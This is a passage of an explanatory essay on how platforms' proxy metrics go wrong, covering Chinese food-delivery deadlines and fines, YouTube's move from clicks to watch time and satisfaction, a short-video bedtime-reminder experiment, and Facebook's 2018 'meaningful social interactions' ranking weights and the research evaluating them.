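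### Minimum times and red lights

*对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (上海市市场监督管理局, 2026), another of the Shanghai regulator's replies, describes two later rules that resemble the floor in the worked example. In 2023 a local trade association told platforms to allow at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 km and 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5 km. Under a voluntary national standard from December 2025, platforms should assume an average riding speed of no more than 15 km/h. *Food delivery platforms set for healthier growth* (Fan, 2025) reports that the government had consulted the public on draft rules that September.

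The Shanghai floor is so low that it would have allowed every cut Renwu's station manager described, since even the last one left 38 minutes for 3 km. In the worked example it would never take effect, because the allowance stops falling at 32 minutes. The national standard is better targeted, since it gives a courier 12 minutes to ride 3 km however fast other couriers have been riding. But it sets no minimum for the whole delivery, so a platform could follow it and still allow too little time for a slow kitchen. The regulator says no national or local law sets a delivery time.

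Platforms have also begun to compensate couriers for red lights. Meituan has used an algorithm that extends the deadline by the average wait at each junction on the route, according to *美团推进算法治理优化* (云飞, 2026). This makes the deadline more realistic, but a courier who runs the light gets the same extension and still saves the time he would have spent waiting.

The version introduced in parts of Suzhou in July 2026 records how long each courier actually waits at red lights and adds that time to his deadline. Running a light therefore gives him no extra time to meet the deadline, although he still finishes sooner and can take another order. Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD, a newer rival, promised in August to introduce this version in Beijing, according to Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026). A courier in Tianjin told Xinhua that the limit for 30-minute orders rose to about 50 minutes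 in heavy rain.

Meituan also pays couriers to stop at red lights. In 2025 it spent 70 million yuan on nearly 1.28 million of these rewards, or about 55 yuan each.

### From fines to points

Meituan began replacing fines for full-time couriers in 2022, according to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (赵, 2026). In December 2024 it started a trial in Quanzhou in which gig couriers lost points for lateness and earned them for punctuality. The company later turned this into a scheme modelled on driving-licence points and extended it nationwide. In November 2026 China's national trade union federation announced that 18 delivery, freight and ride-hailing platforms had signed agreements on their algorithms and work rules, and that Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale had stopped fining couriers for lateness altogether.

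Lateness can still cost a courier money. Meituan can require couriers with too few points to attend training or temporarily stop them from taking orders, and Taobao Flash Sale pays extra to couriers with high service scores. But a single late order no longer costs a courier half of that order's fee, so couriers have less reason to run red lights.

Meituan also gives couriers a safety score based partly on traffic violations and accidents. Those with low scores get fewer orders or have to take safety training, according to 上海市市场监督管理局's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026). Unlike the time and distance scores in the 2024 paper, this one makes dangerous riding affect who gets work. It may also discourage couriers from reporting minor accidents.

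After the fines ended in some of the trial cities, the share of late orders rose by about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). This suggests that platforms hardly needed the fines to get food delivered on time. The figures are weaker evidence about safety, because couriers may have slowed down and still met deadlines that had enough slack, or piece rates and points may have kept them riding as fast as before. One courier said that he no longer panicked at red lights. Another, who was usually on time anyway, noticed little difference and wanted 5 to 10 more minutes per delivery.

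Neither these results nor the figures on rewards and rest breaks that Meituan released in June 2026 include injuries, so they cannot show whether the roads have become safer for couriers. Meituan introduced the points scheme in some cities before others, so researchers could compare casualties per million deliveries in the two groups. Shanghai's traffic police already compile some of the necessary data, on couriers' accidents and violations, and use it to send risk warnings to the platforms.

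## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction

Meituan mostly softened the penalties around its delivery-time targets, while YouTube changed its target. Its software once ranked videos mainly by how likely people were to click on them. In 2012 the company switched to how long people would watch, and it later added predictions of how they would rate a video in a survey. Each change fixed a weakness in the previous proxy. Critics accuse the system of leading viewers towards extreme videos and of keeping them watching longer than they want to. The evidence for these two charges is quite different.

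### From clicks to minutes

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team valued views above everything else. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, engineers set a machine-learning system to maximise clicks, and views surged. But when they looked at how people were behaving, they saw that viewers often hopped from one video to the next instead of finishing a long one, partly because the recommendations poorly matched what they wanted.

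In March 2012 YouTube began choosing suggested videos by watch time. Daily views fell about 20% in one day, and Goodrow recalled in an article that VideoNuze reproduces that "Everyone was about to go into therapy!" The change would have failed an A/B test scored on views.

YouTube explained its reasons that August in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The old ranking had rewarded videos that attracted clicks, even if people abandoned them straight away, so watch time was a better proxy for what viewers wanted. The post also gave a business reason for increasing watch time. People watched 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the company had "a lot of growing to do". In October YouTube made the same change to search, where its experiments had shown "less clicking, more watching".

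### How the 2016 system ranked videos

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, describes a later version of the recommendation system. It worked in two stages because scoring millions of videos in detail every time somebody opened the app would have taken too long.

The first stage picked a few hundred candidates. A neural network turned the viewer's recent watches and searches, and details such as location, into a list of numbers called a vector. Each video also had a vector. Training adjusted the numbers so that a viewer's vector lay close to those of the videos the viewer went on to watch, and the system then picked the videos with the nearest vectors. *Telepath* (2017), a paper on a different recommender, points out that any video without a learned vector got a vector of zeros, so the system could not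 tell such videos apart. The engineers trained this stage on all YouTube viewing, including videos embedded in other websites, because the system would have had trouble surfacing new videos if it had learned only from viewing that came from recommendations.

The second stage estimated how many minutes of viewing each candidate would bring each time the app showed it. The engineers adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. In training, a showing without a click counted once, and a showing with a click counted in proportion to the minutes watched. If the app shows a video *N* times and *k* people click and watch for *T*₁, …, *T*ₖ minutes, the model learns the odds

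(*T*₁ + … + *T*ₖ) ÷ (*N* − *k*).

The average watch time per showing is the same sum divided by *N*. Most showings get no click, so *N* − *k* is close to *N* and the odds are close to the expected watch time. For example, a video with 1,000 showings, 50 clicks and 600 minutes of viewing has odds of 600 ÷ 950, or 0.63, and an average of 0.60 minutes per showing.

### Surveys and the 2019 paper

People will watch hours of video they don't think much of. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it measured using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. Arab News describes a later update that used a huge, ongoing survey to predict which videos people would rank among the best they had watched recently.

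In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Goodrow explains that YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so a model trained on the answers predicts how everyone else would have rated the video. The same year, a user asked whether it was better for someone to watch half of a five-minute video or three minutes of a ten-minute one. Goodrow replied that it depended on which video the viewer was likely to find more satisfying (Tubefilter, 2021).

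*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019), by Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google, describes a version of YouTube's recommender that combined these aims. For each candidate video, the model predicted both engagement, such as clicks and time watched, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. The system multiplied these predictions together, using weights that staff tuned by hand. The engineers also corrected for position, since people click on the top item partly because it is at the top. Without that correction, the model would have learned to favor some videos partly because the system had already ranked them highly.

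Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, cites the 2019 paper in arguing that YouTube still put engagement ahead of people's well-being. The paper shows that clicks and watch time stayed in the formula, but it does not give the weights, so readers cannot tell how often satisfaction prevailed when it conflicted with engagement.

Both papers are now dated. *PLUM* (2025), a paper by Google engineers, describes adapting a large language model to generate candidate videos directly instead of searching for nearby vectors. YouTube's public account of its aims has changed less. Todd Beaupré, who works on recommendations there, said in a 2025 interview reported by Search Engine Journal that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. YouTube's guide *How YouTube recommends videos* groups its measures of a video's performance into appeal (do people choose it?),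 engagement (how long do they watch?) and satisfaction (do they enjoy it?). The guide does not give their weights either.

### Three videos in three orders

The next table uses invented figures for three videos, each shown 1,000 times. The last column is the total minutes multiplied by the share of viewers who give the video four or five stars.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Share giving 4–5 stars | Minutes weighted by rating |
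|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A celebrity "secret" that never comes | 120 | 1 | 120 | 20% | 24 |
| A compilation of people shouting at each other | 50 | 12 | 600 | 30% | 180 |
| How to fix a dripping tap | 60 | 5 | 300 | 90% | 270 |

The celebrity video ranks first by clicks, the shouting video by minutes watched, and the tap video by survey answers. The tap video also ranks first when the system multiplies minutes by the rating. If staff reduce the survey's influence by using the square root of the rating instead, the shouting video scores 600 × √0.3, or about 329, and the tap video scores 300 × √0.9, or about 285, so the shouting video ranks first again. A company can therefore truthfully say that it ranks by satisfaction, even though a small change in the survey's weight can change which video people see.

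Even if survey responses are weighted heavily, each one rates only a single video. Someone who watches 20 videos in a row may give each of them five stars and still wish they had gone to bed after the second.

### Extreme content

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called YouTube "the Great Radicalizer" in *The New York Times*. After she watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies, the site recommended white supremacist rants. She argued that people keep watching when each video goes a little further than the last, so software built to hold their attention will recommend such videos.

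*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), by Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, offered some support. The researchers collected about 331,000 videos from 349 channels, with more than 72 million comments. Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. This shows that they moved towards more extreme content, but it doesn't show why. In recommendations collected without a viewing history, alt-right channels could be reached only through YouTube's channel recommendations, not its video recommendations.

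In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures. YouTube reported that December that Americans were spending 70% less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. YouTube's guide still lists the policy, which in effect penalizes these videos. Navigation apps have no similar penalty for small streets.

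Later researchers have tried to separate what YouTube's software recommends from what viewers want. Researchers writing for Brookings explain that donated viewing histories mix the two, and that recommendations collected by a program miss the personalisation real users get. They therefore had 527 users start from an assigned video and click on recommendations according to a fixed rule. The recommendations became somewhat narrower ideologically, but very few users ended up among extreme videos.

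The best evidence for the years before the 2019 change comes from *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2021), which tracked the web browsing of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience, and the study found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused their viewing. Many of these viewers also read far-right websites, which suggests that they were already interested in such content. The data covered only desktop computers, so the study would have missed a different pattern on phones.

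Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined a survey with browsing data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist and "alternative" channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial or gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended these channels to non-subscribers.

Studies using automated accounts have had more mixed results. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 accounts, each with a viewing history that imitated a particular political leaning. As the accounts followed successive recommendations, YouTube recommended conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels more often, especially to accounts on the far right. Such recommendations never exceeded 2.5% of the total, but more than a third of the accounts received at least one. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) compared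 accounts that copied real people's viewing with accounts that copied it for a while and then only followed recommendations. Following recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average, and the difference was largest for heavy viewers of partisan videos.

The evidence gives little support to the claim that YouTube pushes ordinary viewers towards extremism. However, the later audits tested the successor to the 2018 system, so they can't rule out that the earlier system did this, and only the browsing study covers that period directly. Averages can also hide harm to a small group, as city-wide traffic totals can hide a single overloaded street. The ranking model shows subscribers to extremist channels more of those channels' videos because it correctly predicts that they will watch them.

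### Evidence of compulsive use

The evidence that people watch more than they want to is stronger. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 Americans on their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube. When participants could limit their own future screen time, they cut their use by about 16%, which suggests they had been using the apps more than they wanted to. Others were paid to use the apps less and still used them less after the payments stopped, a sign of habit. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of use.

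That figure depends on their economic model and on volunteers who let an app track them. It also covers everything that makes a phone hard to put down, so the share due to the ranking is unknown. But it shows why watch time is an unreliable guide to what people want. A formal model of users with inconsistent preferences gives a precise account of this conflict between what people watch and what they want. YouTube users also told Mozilla that they watched "guilty pleasures" and clickbait that they did not want the site to recommend again.

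### The American trials and European action

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman known as KGM, or Kaley. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports an award of $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. American law protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so jurors had to ignore the videos' content, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications.

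The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Google's spokesman said the case misunderstood YouTube, which he called "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site" (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026).

The verdict concerns one person, so it cannot show how common such harm is. It also concerns features such as autoplay, which starts the next video whether YouTube ranks videos by clicks, watch time or survey answers, although the ranking does affect how tempting that video is.

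Most of the cases that followed ended in settlements, which leave the question of harm undecided. YouTube, Meta, TikTok and Snap settled with a Kentucky school district in May, in a test case for about 1,200 similar ones, according to Fortune (2026). The Star's *YouTube nears $3 billion settlement with US school districts over addiction claims* (2026) reports that YouTube agreed in principle in November to pay about $3 billion to thousands of districts. Deccan Chronicle's *YouTube Nears $3 Billion Settlement With US School Districts Over Addiction Claims* (2026) adds that the deal includes safeguards for teenagers and depends on a majority of districts joining. If the districts are right about the costs they bore, those costs are an externality that a survey of viewers would not have measured.

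Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August went further in changing the product itself. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift, and an optional feed without personalisation. Meta also agreed to hide the number of likes from young users and to pay up to $18 billion over ten years, without admitting wrongdoing. That total includes a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Holt (2026) reports in *Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit* that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok the same day to set time limits too. Meta had an obvious interest in this, because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can switch to another app.

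A time limit, like a turn ban on a road, does not change the software's objective. During the two hours, the software can keep maximising whatever it maximised before.

The European Union regulates design directly. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so the regulator does not have to prove that a feature harmed a particular person. In 2024 TikTok promised to withdraw a scheme in Europe that rewarded users of its Lite app for watching videos, and the European Commission made the promise binding. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the addictive design of TikTok's main app broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok introduce effective screen-time breaks, including at night. A company can respond to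 a preliminary finding before any final decision, and this one did not concern YouTube.

### Sleep reminders that increased late-night viewing

One of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use by adding bedtime reminders to the feed, but late-night use went up. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses the experiment, which ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities had recorded clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform added a fixed bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once one of the clips had appeared in their feed.

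The average user gets about 400 recommendations a day, so the change affected at most one in 400, or 0.25%, on a single day. Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder at all, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The researchers compared 100,000 users from each group:

| | Late-night use | All use of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | up 14.75% | up 2.18% |
| Following weeks | up 3.6–6.9% through week 8 | up 0.8–1.0% through week 6 |

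Their explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content and had no data that could reveal the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it shows a user a category only if it estimates that he will watch at least 8% of the videos. He has watched one of the 20 celebrity videos it has shown him, so the estimate is 5% and it stops showing them. The estimate then can't change, even if his tastes do. If the campaign inserts one more celebrity video and he watches it, the estimate rises to 2 out of 21, or 9.5%, and the recommender shows him celebrity videos again, even after the campaign ends.

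The recommender treated a video urging viewers to go to bed like any other video. If someone watched it to the end, the recommender counted that as evidence of what they liked. The platform's staff knew about the harm to sleep and were trying to reduce it, but they changed one input to the ranking and left its objective unchanged.

Changes in the feed fit this account. The recommender gave more space to categories that fans of celebrity videos also tended to watch, and less to books, cars and news. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended, which the researchers attribute to better matching.

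The effect is better supported than the mechanism. The researchers could not inspect the model, so they inferred its updates from the feeds. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, while games rose by 3.9%, which is odd if the system had underrated celebrity videos. Among users who saw a reminder only because of the bonus, the estimates imply that late-night use nearly doubled in the campaign week, which is a lot to attribute to one short clip. The clips may also have worked as advertisements for the app, which Luo and colleagues consider less likely but cannot rule out.

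The main result looks solid. The analysis overstates its precision by counting each user's eight days as independent observations. But even if all eight days carried the same information, the margins of error would be less than three times as wide, and both increases in the campaign week would still be distinguishable from zero.

A one-week A/B test would have detected the surprising result, because use rose immediately, but it would have missed most of the total increase. The increases of 0.8–1.0% in each of the next six weeks add up to more than twice the campaign week's increase in overall use. If the feedback loop were slower, a short test could end before the model had retrained on the new data, and staff would see only how people reacted to the old recommendations.

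Even a longer test can't fully separate the treatment and control groups, because they share one recommender, much as drivers with different versions of an app share the same roads. Data from the treatment group can change the control group's feed, so Luo and colleagues treat their estimates as lower bounds. Creators also adapt. When YouTube began rewarding watch time, they had a reason to make longer videos, and those videos were available to both groups in every later test.

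## Facebook's 2018 change to rank by "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed and presented the change as a way to bring friends and family closer together. Its proxy for closeness was a weighted count of comments, reactions and reshares, and people produce many of these when they argue. Publishers and political parties, like video creators, watch what a ranking system rewards, and several told Facebook that the change was pushing them to post things they would rather not.

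### What Facebook wanted

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that he was changing product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions", according to Lincoln Daily News' *Facebook to emphasize friends, not news*. Staff shortened the phrase to MSI. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

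Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the system would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends. His examples were a friend's post asking for advice or travel recommendations and a news article that prompts a lot of discussion. He also promised to keep demoting "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, in The Wall Street Journal, that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two motives are compatible because, as an employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

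Much of what outsiders know about the formula comes from documents that Frances Haugen, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, disclosed in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues count more than 1,300 of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. Many are posts by individual employees rather than company decisions. In Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker warns that readers unfamiliar with the company's internal posting culture can easily misread them.

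### Thirty points for a comment

Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. People cared more about who responded than how they responded. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

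Staff also used experiments in which some posts were given extra likes or comments to predict how many new posts people would write in return. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, which was not necessarily what they found meaningful.

In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different values for event replies.) Roughly speaking, a comment needed at least five different words to be significant, and its score did not depend on whether it was kind. Facebook could multiply the total by 0.5 if the people involved were connected only through a group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

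Suppose the system correctly predicts how 1,000 people would respond to two posts. The counts are invented, and the points appear in brackets.

| Post | Likes | Reactions | Reshares without text | Long comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's wedding photo | 200 (200) | 40 "love" (200) | 2 (10) | 5 (150) | 560 |
| A post blaming cyclists for the town's traffic | 30 (30) | 50 "angry" (250) | 10 (50) | 30 (900) | 1,230 |

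The cycling post scores more than twice as high as the photo, even though three times as many people clicked "like" or "love" on the photo as clicked anything on the cycling post. Most of the cycling post's points come from comments, so it would still outscore the photo, with 980, if angry reactions earned no points. The multipliers make more difference. The cycling post's score drops to 369, below the photo's, if the people arguing are all strangers, but only to 615, still above the photo's, if they belong to the same local group.

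BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If every comment was long enough to count, together they were worth as much as 480,000 likes in Facebook's ranking, before any multiplier.

Some users also learned to game the count. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, in The Washington Post, that until 2020 a comment of just "yes" or a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes.

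### The angry reaction

In 2017, Facebook began counting each reaction emoji as five likes because it reasoned that choosing one took more effort than a like and showed a stronger feeling. It cut the weight to four in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. In September 2020, it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Zuckerberg had at one point encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show dislike, but using it led the system to show them more similar content.

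A staff member had warned early on that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Colleagues proposed lowering the reaction's weight that year, but Facebook kept it. Facebook finally changed its decision because research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Even then, Metz reports, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

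After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off. The relatively small number of "angry" clicks helps to explain this. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points each, "angry" clicks would have earned about 2 billion points and "love" clicks 55 billion, compared with 63 billion for "like". Facebook could remove such a small part of the total with little effect on activity. For the same reason, the "angry" reaction probably shaped the feed less than the 30 points given for a comment.

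Facebook also tried to push harmful posts down by cutting their scores, often in half. The average post scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion, so halving their scores still left them at the top of the feed. Similarly, a navigation app that applies a percentage penalty to a residential street will still send drivers down it when the queue on the main road is long enough.

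### Credit for reactions further down the chain

Another part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the system expected people to comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. In a simplified form,

score = points expected from this viewer + (chance that he reshares it) × (points the reshare would then gather).

Say a man is likely to give 2 points' worth of reactions to his cousin's holiday photo and 1 point's worth to a political rumour. He has a 0.1% chance of resharing the photo, which would gather 20 points from his friends, and a 2% chance of resharing the rumour, which would gather 300. The photo scores 2 + (0.1% × 20) = 2.02, and the rumour scores 1 + (2% × 300) = 7. He would respond more to the photo, but he sees the rumour first because of how people he may never meet would respond to it.

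The ranking term that rewards long chains of reshares favours provocative posts. To be reshared several times in a chain, a post has to get a response from strangers. Posts that provoke outrage do that well, while a cousin's holiday photo interests only people who know the cousin. Facebook's researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares." Rewarding long chains also works against the stated aim of favouring friends and family.

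### Warnings and proposed fixes

In the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook in surveys that their feeds had got worse. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official that the ranking "isn't actually rewarding content that drives meaningful social interactions" and that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of the year, so Peretti had an interest in complaining. But in November a Facebook researcher checked links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites, and found that posts with more negative comments got more clicks, a result the researcher compared to feeding users fast food.

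An internal Facebook report from April 2019 recorded political parties' complaints about the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works". Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

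By then staff were proposing repairs. Hagey and Horwitz, Merrill and Oremus, and TIME reported what became of them:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight of reactions common on toxic posts, worldwide (2019) | Declined | Caution about treating emotions differently |
| Drop the downstream term for civic and health posts | Adopted, spring 2020 | Tests showed less false content |
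| Drop it for most other posts too | Declined, April 2020 | Zuckerberg did not want to reduce engagement |
| Limit "manufactured virality" from reshares of unoriginal content | Shelved, 2020 | Other projects had "a clearer integrity impact" |
| Give the angry reaction no weight | Adopted, September 2020 | Users disliked receiving it |

Anna Stepanov, who led the team that presented the downstream proposal, wrote afterwards that Zuckerberg was open to testing it, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." He was using MSI to judge a change meant to correct MSI's flaws as a proxy. Because MSI counted angry comments, any change that discouraged them would lower it.

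Removing the downstream term from all content, not just political posts, would avoid relying on Facebook's software to recognise which posts were political. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated plan for a month-long test in countries at risk of violence, notes that the software missed many political posts there. The plan proposes testing the removal of the term from all content, along with limits on fast-moving reshares and on posts several reshares from their source. It also argues that such rules are easier to defend than judgements about individual posts.

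Facebook acted faster when the formula reduced its number of users. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people in India who used the Android app each day. By the end of September, the company had 11 countries on a "more balanced strategy" with more video. Facebook did not remove the downstream term from civic and health posts until 2020.

### Facebook's defence

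Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, denied that a ranking change was "the source of the world's divisions". Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in autumn 2021, argues that American polarisation began rising decades before social media and has fallen in some countries where many people use it. The memo says the change did make people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle", but that hate speech was down to about 0.05% of what people saw. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company had tested several versions before the launch and that the new ranking was not a "sea change", since the old one had also counted likes, comments and shares.

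The point about history is a good answer to the claim that Facebook is to blame for polarisation as a whole, but it does not answer the narrower complaint that the formula rewarded attacks. The figure for hate speech does not answer that complaint either, because a harsh attack on a rival party is usually not hate speech.

Evidence for the narrower complaint is uneven. The Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own tactics. A security firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, but the clashes themselves could explain that. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study in which engagement with local Republican parties' pages rose by autumn 2018 on Facebook but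 not on Twitter. This makes a general shift in political mood a less likely cause, but Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not tell what had caused the rise without seeing the algorithm.

Facebook's own tests are stronger evidence because they changed one part of the formula at a time, which makes the cause much clearer. Users saw less harmful content when the company removed the downstream term from civic and health posts, or stopped counting angry reactions. But the tests did not measure what parties and publishers chose to write.

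### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta's researchers changed the feeds of consenting users for three months. In one experiment, with about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, some users got a chronological feed with the newest posts first, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Another, *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, summarises the results, here for Facebook:

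| | Usual ranking | Chronological feed | No reshares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% | 51.1% |
| Content from the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | – | up by more than two-thirds | down |
| Uncivil content | – | down by almost half | – |
| Time on Facebook | – | down substantially | down about 5% |
| Polarisation | – | no significant difference | no significant difference |

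People without reshares also saw less political news of every kind, and those in the sample knew less about current events.

Comparing Facebook's ranking with a chronological feed partly supports its critics. Ranking roughly doubled the uncivil content people saw, as one would expect if it rewarded arguments. But it also kept out many untrustworthy sources, presumably because Facebook demoted them, which a chronological feed doesn't do. An expert commenting for Tech Policy Press called a chronological feed an unreasonable alternative because it doesn't penalize people who post constantly.

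Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later disputed the result on untrustworthy sources in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment, and that the dates and effects of many remain secret. In separate data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until the following March. For part of the experiment, the usual feed therefore contained less untrustworthy news than it normally would.

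Their 24% figure weakens the original result but does not reverse it. In the experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut that content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout, then without them the ranked feed would have had 0.591 ÷ 0.76, or about 78%, as much as the chronological feed, which is still 22% less. This adjustment is rough because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently. It may be too large, since the experiment began on 24 September, weeks before the election. It may also be too small, since a surge of false claims about the result could have hidden some of the measures' effect.

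According to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editor of *Science* decided that the experiment, which the journal had published, needed no correction, and Meta said it had been open with the researchers. Facebook's 2021 memo had compared the emergency measures to "shutting down an entire town's roads and highways" over a threat in one neighbourhood. The company kept a few of the measures permanently and withdrew others once it judged that conditions were back to normal.

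Neither experiment tested the 2018 change. By late September 2020, Facebook had dropped the downstream term for civic and health posts, and it was setting the weight of the angry reaction to zero as the experiments began. The usual feed was therefore a partly corrected version of the 2018 formula, and a chronological feed is not the ranking Facebook used in 2017.

The experiments also could not detect the harm that the parties described. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, whose own experiment concerns X, points out that these experiments do not capture how ranking changes what people produce. A party that had switched to 80% negative posts because of the formula would have kept posting them, and the feeds of users in every group would have drawn on the same posts.

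The findings on attitudes are evidence against the claim that a different feed would quickly make Americans less hostile to each other. In another experiment, cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on attitudes. Links to political news made up only about 4% of what American adults saw on Facebook, so ranking had limited room to change anyone's politics in three months.

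### Ranking since 2021

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. This was close to what staff had asked for, at least for politics. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that the downsides of relying on engagement for such sensitive topics outweighed the benefits. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports, based on users' reactions to millions of posts, that news also became less visible.

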